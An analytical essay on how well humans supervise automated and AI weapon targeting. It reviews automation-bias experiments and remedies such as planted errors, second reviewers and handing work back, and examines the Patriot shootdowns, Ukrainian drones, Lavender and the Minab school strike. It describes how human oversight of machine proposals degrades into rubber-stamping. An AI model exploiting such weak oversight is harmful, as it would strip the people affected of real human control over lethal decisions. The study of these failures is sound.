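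Professional pilots in a more realistic simulator behaved similarly to the students, who were pressing buttons for course credit and had little at stake. When a cockpit display showed a false message of an engine fire, virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose one.

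In a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, some pilots remembered seeing cues that they had expected but that were not there. An operator who reports seeing a launcher on a truck may therefore be sincere but wrong, which limits what investigators can learn from interviews after a mistaken strike.

Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong recommendations, at best. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among the least experienced and 46% among the most experienced. Reading a mammogram is more like judging a target than responding to a gauge is, because the evidence is ambiguous and a suggestion can change what the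 expert sees in it.

### Identifying aircraft with advice from AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested a military version of the task on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw partly hidden pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers told them the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

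People who knew least about AI changed their answers after about 20% of the AI's suggestions. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, and that further knowledge corrects this. These rates include switches to correct answers, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that people used the advice badly. The drop to 16% also depends on a small group, since three quarters of participants scored below about a third of the maximum on the scale of AI background.

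In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared how two groups did on the same task. One was 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers. The other was 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful viewer could check the answer from the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%.

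Those percentages understate the problem because they are based on all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. A separate analysis looked at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. The predicted rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

The cadets' lower rate is encouraging, but training may not have caused it. Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right and civilians 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference in rates remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill at the task probably does not explain all of it. But the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar, and the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones.

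Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. Only about half the rounds offered correct advice, so this would mean almost nobody took it. The count probably includes people who kept their first answer because it was already right, so it is weak evidence that cadets distrust good advice.

Both surveys also differ from approve-or-deny oversight because participants had to commit to their own answer before they saw the machine's. A drone supervisor usually sees the machine's label first, so the cadets' 8% may be lower than the rate to expect from officers who start with a picture already marked "launcher". The cadets were also not at the end of a long shift and had not spent months using software that was nearly always right.

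### When most rejections are mistakes

Suppose software makes 200 proposals and 2% are wrong. The supervisor catches half of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the sound ones.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals | 186 | 10 | 196 |
| Wrong proposals | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 188 | 12 | 200 |

The supervisor rejects 12 proposals, ten of them by mistake. The supervisor is ten times as likely to reject a wrong proposal as a sound one, but there are 49 times as many sound ones.

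If commanders review each rejection, they will tell the supervisor "you were wrong" five times as often as "you were right". The supervisor may get no feedback on the two wrong approvals, because nobody may ever find out who was in the truck. A supervisor who learns from this feedback will reject less often. One who approves everything will even be more accurate, since the machine is right 98% of the time alone and only 94% with supervision.

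Raw accuracy is a poor measure because it counts a missed launcher and a destroyed family car as equal errors. The supervisor prevents two wrong strikes but also blocks about ten sound ones, so supervision is worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than about five times as bad as a missed target. A unit that scores its supervisors by how often they agree with the software, or by how many targets they lose, will train them to approve strikes they should reject. Habits of trust can form across a whole organisation, as they did among the crews of the Patriot air defence system.

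### Rare errors and fading attention

In the example, one proposal in 50 is wrong, and people are bad at finding things that seldom appear. Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues (2005) had volunteers search images resembling X-rays of luggage for tools. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools, but when only 1% did, they missed 30%. The tools were no harder to see, but the volunteers had become quicker to decide that there was nothing there.

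Reliable automation has a similar effect. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had 40 people track a target and manage fuel in a simulated flight while software monitored the engine readings. The participants also had to catch any engine fault the software missed. They caught 33% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. People who had only the engine readings to watch caught nearly all the failures, whether the software's reliability was constant or not.

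That last result suggests that the participants could have watched the engine but chose to focus on their other tasks. This was reasonable because those tasks needed constant work and the software usually did its job. A drone supervisor faces the same choice when one screen shows a fuel warning and another shows a routine proposal.

Attention can also drift when there is no competing task. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, link poor monitoring to mind wandering, or thinking about things unrelated to the task. An operator whose mind is wandering may still be looking at the right display, so no one could tell from a log showing that the image was open for 20 seconds whether the operator had examined it.

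Experiments tend to include frequent machine errors because researchers cannot wait weeks for one. Skitka's aid failed at 12% of events, and the advice in the aircraft surveys was wrong about half the time. Weapons software that commanders were willing to use would presumably fail less often, so in this respect laboratory results probably overstate how well supervisors would catch errors in service.

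### Losing track of the situation

A supervisor can be alert and still not understand what is going on. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied this by having people choose navigation routes with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions by applying stored rules. The help ranged from none to full automation. People who had relied on more automation had poorer situation awareness and took longer to decide once the system failed.

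They could still report the basic facts on the display, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris attribute this to people watching a program produce an answer instead of working it out themselves. In the truck example, a supervisor might know the truck's speed and position but not realise that it has been following a school bus for ten minutes.

In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) tested which parts of a task people need to keep. Thirty students eliminated coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen, with the work divided between person and computer in ten different ways. In some trials, the researchers returned full control to the student for one minute, three times in ten minutes. In others, they froze the simulation and asked the student what was on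 the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

When the automation worked normally, students handled the most targets if they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a later account of this work, reported, however, that when the automation failed, students recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. It also found that automating the choice among options lowered workload and raised situation awareness. Automation therefore does not always reduce awareness, because it can free a person to look around if they use the time to do so.

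*Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes a more typical result from Marquez and Cummings, whose participants performed better with a path proposed by automation than with one they had planned themselves, but knew less about the situation. The same review compares failures of heavily automated systems to felling trees: "the higher they are, the further they fall". *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls it a conundrum that each improvement in reliability makes a person less likely to be able to take over when needed.

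If an armed drone's recognition software fails, the supervisor may have to take over and resume the search by hand. To do that, the supervisor needs to know which vehicles the drone has already examined, which way the suspect truck went and where friendly troops are. A supervisor who had only approved or denied requests might need several minutes to work this out, which is longer than most veto windows.

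### Skill fade

Skills fade over months or years, so the loss is hard to measure in a short laboratory session. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, with varying amounts of automation switched off. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that the automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

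A 2025 study of Polish hospitals found a possible decline in visual judgment among doctors who used AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors who examined patients' bowels for growths that can become cancer. Before their hospitals introduced AI that marks suspicious tissue, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients. Once they were used to the AI, they found growths in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. But the doctors were specialists doing their ordinary work, and the decline appeared within months.

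Both studies suggest that supervisors should worry more about the skill of judging evidence than about the skill of handling a control stick. This is a problem for approve-or-deny oversight, which depends on judging evidence. A former Reaper sensor operator has spent hundreds of hours watching people on the ground and can use that experience to judge a proposed target. A recruit who starts by approving labelled images may never develop that skill, and refresher training can't restore a skill the recruit never had.

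### Compared with an unaided human

Those who favour machine advice object that it is unfair to count only the errors people make with an aid, because people without one make errors too. They think it is more useful to compare how well the two groups do overall.

Skitka's experiment supports them. The aid gave correct prompts at 88 of the 100 events. Students with the aid responded correctly to 83 of those. Students without it responded correctly to only 72, because they were busy with the joystick and missed some events. On the other 12 events, where the aid was silent or wrong, aided students gave about six fewer correct responses than unaided students. Over all 100 events, aided students averaged 88.7 correct responses and unaided students 83.7.

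Two other experiments had similar results. The students in Kaber and Endsley's experiment missed the most targets under manual control, and manual control also led to the most wrong strikes in the MIT drone experiment.

The aid's net benefit depends on how serious each error is. In Skitka's case, the aid prevented 11 errors and introduced six, so it does net harm if the new errors are more than about 1.8 times as bad as the old ones. Missing a gauge and resetting it needlessly may be about equally bad, but failing to spot a launcher and firing at a civilian truck are not.

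If the students had always followed the aid, they would have given 88 correct responses, less than one below their actual score. They corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 failures but answered incorrectly on five events where it had been right. Their supervision therefore changed which errors occurred but barely reduced the total.

The choice of unaided human also affects the comparison. A supervisor who has 20 seconds to judge an image of a truck may do better if the image is labelled, but a Predator crew that watched the same truck for an hour might do better still. Commanders who use new software as a reason to cut the time for each decision should compare the faster process with the slower crew it replaced.

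### Showing reasons and confidence

Automation bias is easier to resist when people can tell which recommendations are doubtful. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 flight instructors, who flew simulated approaches with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its confidence change from moment to moment. This second group had significantly fewer stalls and was more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

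Explaining a recommendation can also help. In an experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016), people managing unmanned vehicles chose between two plans, one of which the software recommended. They were better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones when the display also showed the software's reasoning and uncertainty, and they took no longer to choose.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang found with their drone alerts that more explanation is not always better. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. The designs that worked best got people to check the output for themselves.

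A reassuring description can also raise trust without prompting anyone to check the advice. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% otherwise. In this experiment, the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong just as often as the other, although trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible as a general rule.

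Displays are much better at showing that something is wrong than at showing why. In Porat and colleagues' health-check study, operators with warnings noticed most faults within about five seconds. Without them, finding the source of a fault took an average of 13 minutes, and the warnings did not reduce that time. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned systems and concluded that existing displays did not meet operators' needs even for one vehicle. For a proposed strike, the most useful addition might be the strongest piece of evidence against it, such as an alternative label or an old position fix, which would take a few seconds to read.

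### Training and planted errors

Telling people to be careful has little effect. In a second experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 144 students fly the simulated flights, alone or in pairs. They told some students that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they had to. They also taught some about the two kinds of automation error and how to avoid them.

Students with the ordinary training followed 3.84 of six wrong instructions on average. Those told they must check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Those who learned about the errors followed 2.59, about a third fewer than with ordinary training. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference.

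A few minutes of explanation prevented a third of these errors, but people with the best training still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. The training also did not reduce omission errors. This makes sense, because an instruction on the screen can remind people to check it, but nothing reminds them to look for an event the machine missed. The students flew shortly after their training, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would last for months.

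A sense of personal responsibility may also matter. Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check, so commanders can't assume that a stern briefing about accountability would have the same effect.

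Planted errors address the problem of rarity by giving supervisors more errors to find. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) gave searchers short bursts of practice with common targets and feedback on each answer. The searchers then kept looking properly through long periods with rare targets and no feedback. Several other attempts to change their behaviour had failed.

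Suppose a drone unit adds 20 known errors to the 200 proposals in the example. Checking them at 20 seconds each takes about seven minutes on top of the original 67. If the supervisor still catches half of the errors, 12 of about 22 rejections will be correct, up from two of 12, so rejecting a proposal no longer feels like a mistake. Commanders can also use the planted errors to estimate how many errors the supervisor catches. They would learn almost nothing from four real errors, but catching ten of 20 planted ones puts the true rate between roughly 30% and 70%.

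A planted proposal in a live weapon system must never be able to cause a launch, and the software has to reveal that it was planted as soon as the supervisor answers. It still takes attention from real targets, so it makes more sense on a quiet patrol, or in a simulator between missions, than during an attack. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because supervisors who practise on obvious mistakes, such as a cow labelled as a tank, may learn to catch only those.

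### A second reviewer

Having two people check every proposal independently looks promising in the table's calculations, which assume that each person catches half of the wrong proposals, mistakenly rejects 5% of the sound ones, and takes 20 seconds per check.

| Arrangement | Wrong proposals approved | Sound proposals rejected | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 2 | 10 | 67 minutes |
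| Two, and either can reject | 1 | 19 | 129 minutes |
| Two, and both must agree to reject | 3 | 0 or 1 | 71 minutes |

Letting either person reject a proposal halves the number of wrong strikes but nearly doubles the checking time and the number of lost targets. Requiring both to agree on a rejection adds only four minutes, because the second person checks only the proposals the first has rejected. This almost eliminates mistaken rejections but lets through one more wrong strike than a single reviewer would.

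Actual pairs did worse than two people checking independently would have. In half of the sessions in Skitka and colleagues' second experiment, both members of a two-person crew were responsible for watching the displays. The pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as people working alone. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, so they could not check full-time, but a second crew member on a drone team would have other work too.

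Two people who look at the same label on the same blurred image will often make the same mistake, and each may count on the other to be careful. A second reviewer is more useful if they see the image without the label or work from a different source, such as a radio intercept or a report from a soldier near the road. Finding a free reviewer and another source may take minutes, so this works better for a planned strike on a building than for defense against an incoming missile.

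Software could act as the second reviewer and would take almost no time. It might catch slips, such as a target inside a no-fire zone, but it could miss the same things as the first program if engineers trained both on similar images. Cook and Smallman warn that using automation to monitor automation gives the operator another system to watch.

### Handing some of the work back

Adaptive automation adjusts how much the machine does based on the operator's workload or performance. It can take over tasks during a crisis and return tasks when the operator has too little to do.

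Parasuraman and two colleagues (1996) tested the second use with the same kind of engine-monitoring task. Participants detected few of the software's failures during their first 40 minutes with it. They then did the monitoring themselves for ten minutes. When the software took over again, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had used the software throughout. It made little difference whether everyone got the task back at a set time or only those who had been performing poorly.

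Ten minutes of manual work takes up a substantial part of a 90-minute session, but it gives the operator practice and a fresh look at the situation. It is therefore one of the few remedies that could help with vigilance, awareness and skill at once. Porat and colleagues cite an experiment by Wilson and Russell in which adjustments based on the individual operator worked better than those based on a group average.

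Switching control between the operator and the software can also cause problems. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cautions that automation can harm overall performance if it only replaces one kind of work with another, and that designers need to consider how people move into and out of automated operation. A system that misjudges workload might give a supervisor control of the camera just as three proposals arrive. An operator who does not notice the switch may assume that the software is still searching.

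As a smaller first step, designers could have the drone software withhold its label on every tenth target until the supervisor has identified the object unaided. This would make approve-or-deny work more like the aircraft surveys, where people committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. If each unaided identification took 40 seconds instead of 20, checking the 200 proposals would take about seven minutes longer. The supervisor would stay in practice, and commanders could keep comparing the supervisor's judgment with the software's. This would not help with vehicles that the software never flagged.

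## What happened when people supervised weapons in war

Few figures from real wars can be compared with these experiments, because armed forces seldom publish how often operators refused strikes or how often those refusals were right. Most of what outsiders know comes from decisions that killed the wrong people. The cases below therefore can't give an error rate for human supervision, but investigators and reporters have worked out, in varying detail, what people saw, how long they had and whether anyone could still have stopped the attack.

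### Uruzgan: a crew that watched for hours

A 2010 strike in Afghanistan is a good baseline because people did nearly all the searching and judging. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) recounts that American special forces set out by helicopter for an operation in Uruzgan province in the early hours of 21 February, escorted by an AC-130 gunship. Before dawn, aircrews noticed three vehicles driving in the area. A Predator crew in Nevada followed them for more than three hours, aiming the camera and interpreting the video without software to pick out targets.

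The Predator crew concluded that the vehicles, which held 30 civilians, were full of insurgents hurrying to attack the American and Afghan troops. Attack helicopters, not the Predator, fired the missiles and rockets, as CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths* explains. The strike killed up to 23 of the civilians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

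Nobody had to rush the attack. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the commander of the AC-130 warned at 05:31 that the gunship had fuel for only five more minutes unless it was going to attack. The ground commander held fire, and the helicopters attacked about three hours later.

Major General Timothy McHale led the Army's investigation. According to a summary on DVIDS, a US military news service, he found that the ground commander was patient but did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were going. He also found that the drone crew reported inaccurately and ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not hostile, and that command posts failed to analyse the crew's conclusion. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, punished six officers.

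Image analysts in Florida, who were watching the same video, reported seeing children. The crew doubted them and told the troops on the ground about "adolescents" instead. When the convoy turned away from the troops, the crew wondered whether it was trying to outflank them.

Automation bias can't explain this, since no software had labelled the vehicles. The crew settled on an interpretation early and fitted later evidence to it. Hours of watching may even have made them more attached to it.

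The ground commander's role was closer to a supervisor's. Other people had watched the video and labeled it, and the commander had no good way to check their label but had to decide whether to attack. If software replaced the crew, the commander would still have the same problem.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system with a radar, missile launchers and a control station where soldiers watch a display. Although it is not a drone, its crews did the same job as a drone operator who approves or denies a machine's decisions. Software detected an object, labelled it and prepared to fire, and a person had to allow or stop the attack. By 2003 the US Army had been working this way for almost 20 years. Two fatal mistakes that spring led to several inquiries.

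*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the Patriot system has two modes. Semi-automatic mode is management by consent, and automatic mode is management by exception. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought its automatic mode was unsuitable for use against aircraft. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few other objects it could hit. Patriot operates in lower airspace that friendly aircraft also use. The Army originally told crews not to use automatic mode, but during the 1991 Gulf War they needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to control each step. The Army came out of the war confident in the automation, and then shortened training and used less experienced crews.

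In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the display showed the battery's crew a threat coming towards them. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the inquiry summary Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004. They fired and killed both airmen in the jet.

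The crew had few ways to check the label. Friendly aircraft normally answer a coded radio signal, but the Tornado did not, probably because its equipment had lost power. The crew also had limited access to a wider picture of who was flying where, which they could have compared with the track. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

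The British investigators found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. They criticised the software's broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, and training that had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. They also thought a delay in firing would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software was likely to reclassify the aircraft as its flight path changed. By their account the crew chose to fire, so requiring human consent would not have been enough to prevent the shootdown.

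After this, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In practice, this changed management by exception into management by consent, using a switch designed for another purpose.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track, which the system reported as an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired an interceptor. As the interceptor neared the place where its target should have been, it switched on its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

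Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. They had no reason to ask whether the F/A-18 was friendly, because the display showed it as a ballistic missile. They could not have found the mistake by studying the same symbol more closely, but a track from a different radar might have revealed it if they had been able to see one and had time to compare the two.

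An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile after launch, saying there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and the board itself criticised that training for favouring rote drills over critical thinking.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's friend-or-foe equipment had performed poorly and that air-defence units had shared too little information. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but during the campaign it engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft passing so many radars, even a tiny chance of misidentifying one could lead to a shootdown.

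By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The software must have handled the great majority of friendly aircraft correctly, so everyday experience would have led crews to think it was very reliable. But when it proposed firing, it was much more likely to be wrong than that experience suggested.

Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory for help, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably in those conditions. Hawley also thinks an inadequately trained crew makes the system fully automatic in practice. The rules had long required "positive human control" without clearly defining it, and decision-makers could claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's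 control station."

Hawley had warned about these problems in a 1992 paper and so has an interest in being proved right, but the British and American inquiries support much of his argument. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the military acquires systems and develops their software. The two explanations are compatible, since a better-trained crew might have questioned the Tornado's label but would still have had broad classification criteria and a battery without its own communications equipment.

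During the war, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, tried to fix the problem by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence and requiring its own approval for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for that, so the batteries were effectively unusable. Luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down. The Army later added another layer of oversight and taught crews to question the software's labels, but in 2017 Hawley still saw the same kinds of mistakes in tests where events departed from the script.

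### Ukrainian drones that finish the attack alone

Patriot crews need automation because missiles are fast, while Ukraine's drone pilots need it mainly because radio links fail. A pilot steers a first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching video from its nose. The link tends to break near the target, where jamming is strong and a low-flying drone may drop out of the line of sight. Terminal guidance lets software fly this last stretch.

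The pilot flies towards the target, finds it on the video and marks it. Software then looks for the marked object in each new frame and steers to keep the drone pointed at it. If the link fails, the drone can carry on because the camera and the computer are on board. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* describes a version for shooting down other drones. The operator confirms a target up to about two kilometres away and presses a button marked Intercept. The drone then flies to the target by itself, though the pilot can still control its thrust or detonate it remotely.

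Once the pilot marks the target, the attack can go ahead without further consent, and the pilot can stop it only while the link works.

Suppose an FPV drone is flying at 100 kilometres an hour and the pilot marks a truck 500 metres ahead, 18 seconds before impact. If jamming cuts the link 300 metres from the truck, the pilot has only seven seconds to change their mind. A designer can set the length of an on-screen countdown, but here the enemy's jammer determines how long the pilot has to veto the strike. Once the link is gone, the drone will hit the truck even if a family has just walked up to it. If the tracker has jumped to a neighbouring vehicle, the pilot may never find out.

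Trench Art, which covers the war, reports that short-range FPV drones were the first to use AI targeting on a large scale, in 2025, and that longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones to strike targets inside Russia in the three months to early September, and that AI guided most of those strikes. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reported in July that Russian jamming had not kept pace.

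Figures on hit rates are less reliable than figures on use. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) estimates that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. At that rate, a unit would need fewer than two drones per hit on average, instead of five to ten. Without mission records, it is hard to know how well this estimate holds across different weather, targets and pilots.

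Pilots' accounts of AI targeting vary. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* reports that a pilot in the Kharkiv region who struck what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away said the hit would have been impossible without the extra guidance. Another pilot, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that the technology was unfinished and did not work well against a vehicle crossing rough ground.

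Finding a target is harder for the software than following one. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, estimated that automatic targeting could capture fewer than half of targets, because the rest are camouflaged. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that every Ukrainian drone company interviewed left the final decision to strike to a human operator. These hit rates don't measure whether the target was the right one, so hitting a farm tractor that the pilot marked by mistake counts as a success.

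The pilot of a short-range FPV drone has at least seen the object before the software takes over. On a longer flight, the link may fail before the target comes into view. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports a Ukrainian ministry's description of drones that find their position by comparing the ground with stored satellite images, then identify military equipment in live video during the final approach. If such a drone lost contact 50 kilometres from its target at 150 kilometres an hour, the last chance to cancel would come 20 minutes before impact. The human would then have approved a place or a type of target, much like an order to attack any launcher in an area.

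It is unclear how often software makes the final identification of a target. The CSIS study found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves, but it predates the mass use of the Hornet, a drone that Janes lists as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Operators may still confirm every target they can see, and the published numbers don't separate those strikes from the ones in which software made the final identification.

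### The Lavender reports

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner *Local Call* published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who had spoken to six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. They said that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants for possible air strikes.

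One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The main check was whether the person was a man. The officers also said the army had tested a sample of the names and knew that about 10% were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

Twenty seconds may be enough to compare a clear picture with a label, but what reviewers checked was at least as serious a problem as how long they took. Confirming that a target is male would catch a woman on the list, but even an hour spent on that check would not reveal that the system had confused a male police officer or rescue worker with a militant.

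The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that software organised information about people and that humans approved the targets, but they disagree about whether those humans judged each target themselves or mostly accepted the software's output. Records of what reviewers opened and for how long could help settle this, but they are not public.

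### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, reports that at least 157 people were killed, most of them children. The case is relevant to drone supervision, even though the missiles were not drones, because American staff had used AI-enabled software to prepare and approve targets very quickly.

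The Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The evidence therefore consists of satellite images, public records and what officials told reporters.

That evidence is strong about who fired and about the condition of the data. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that military investigators had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base. A fence went up between 2013 and 2016, and the school later had its own entrances, a painted sports field and an online presence. But according to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as military, and officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly drew up the coordinates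 without checking that label against current images.

Other people had noticed the problem in time. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the people choosing targets never saw the note. Sources told CNN that senior officers also ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

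AI's role in the strike is much less certain. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites statements in which senior officials acknowledged that US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but nobody has shown that Maven nominated the school. Sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) thought the compound had probably been on a human-made list for years, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again a day or two before the strike. If the reviewers had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it isn't clear whether anyone did.

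Reports also conflict on the role of Claude, a language model incorporated into Maven. The Decoder repeats an earlier report that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets. Even if Claude did suggest those targets, that would not show that the school was among them.

In September, officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review gave Bloomberg an account in which AI played a larger, though still partial, role. They listed overreliance on AI as one cause, alongside old intelligence and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the account, but its headline goes further than the findings. Some personnel at Central Command had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. If so, they took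 the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence had been checked, which is an error of omission even if AI had no part in choosing the target.

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. Albergotti argues in AI's defence that an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have prevented the strike, and that software can do both.

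Critics infer that the campaign moved too fast for a real human check. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a September hearing at which others raised the same concern. The pace suggests this but does not prove it. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but several reviewers can work at once and start days earlier.

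The number of reviewers may matter more. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Working for 48 hours without a break, ten people could have spent about 29 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one person could have spent less than three. According to Erfan's summary, no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. More than 120 days later, the military had not published an account of what happened.

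### Time, evidence and the power to stop

The cases differ in how reliable the accounts are, but they can be compared on three points.

| Case | Time to judge | Evidence beyond the label | Last chance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan | More than three hours | Analysts reported children, and the crew doubted them | Before each helicopter shot |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About a minute | No transponder reply and little of the wider air picture | While the missile was in flight |
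| Patriot and the F/A-18 | Not published | False track on the display; Army board thought other evidence was sufficient | While the missile was in flight |
| Ukrainian FPV drone | The pilot's search, then seconds | The pilot's own view of the target | Near impact, or when the link fails |
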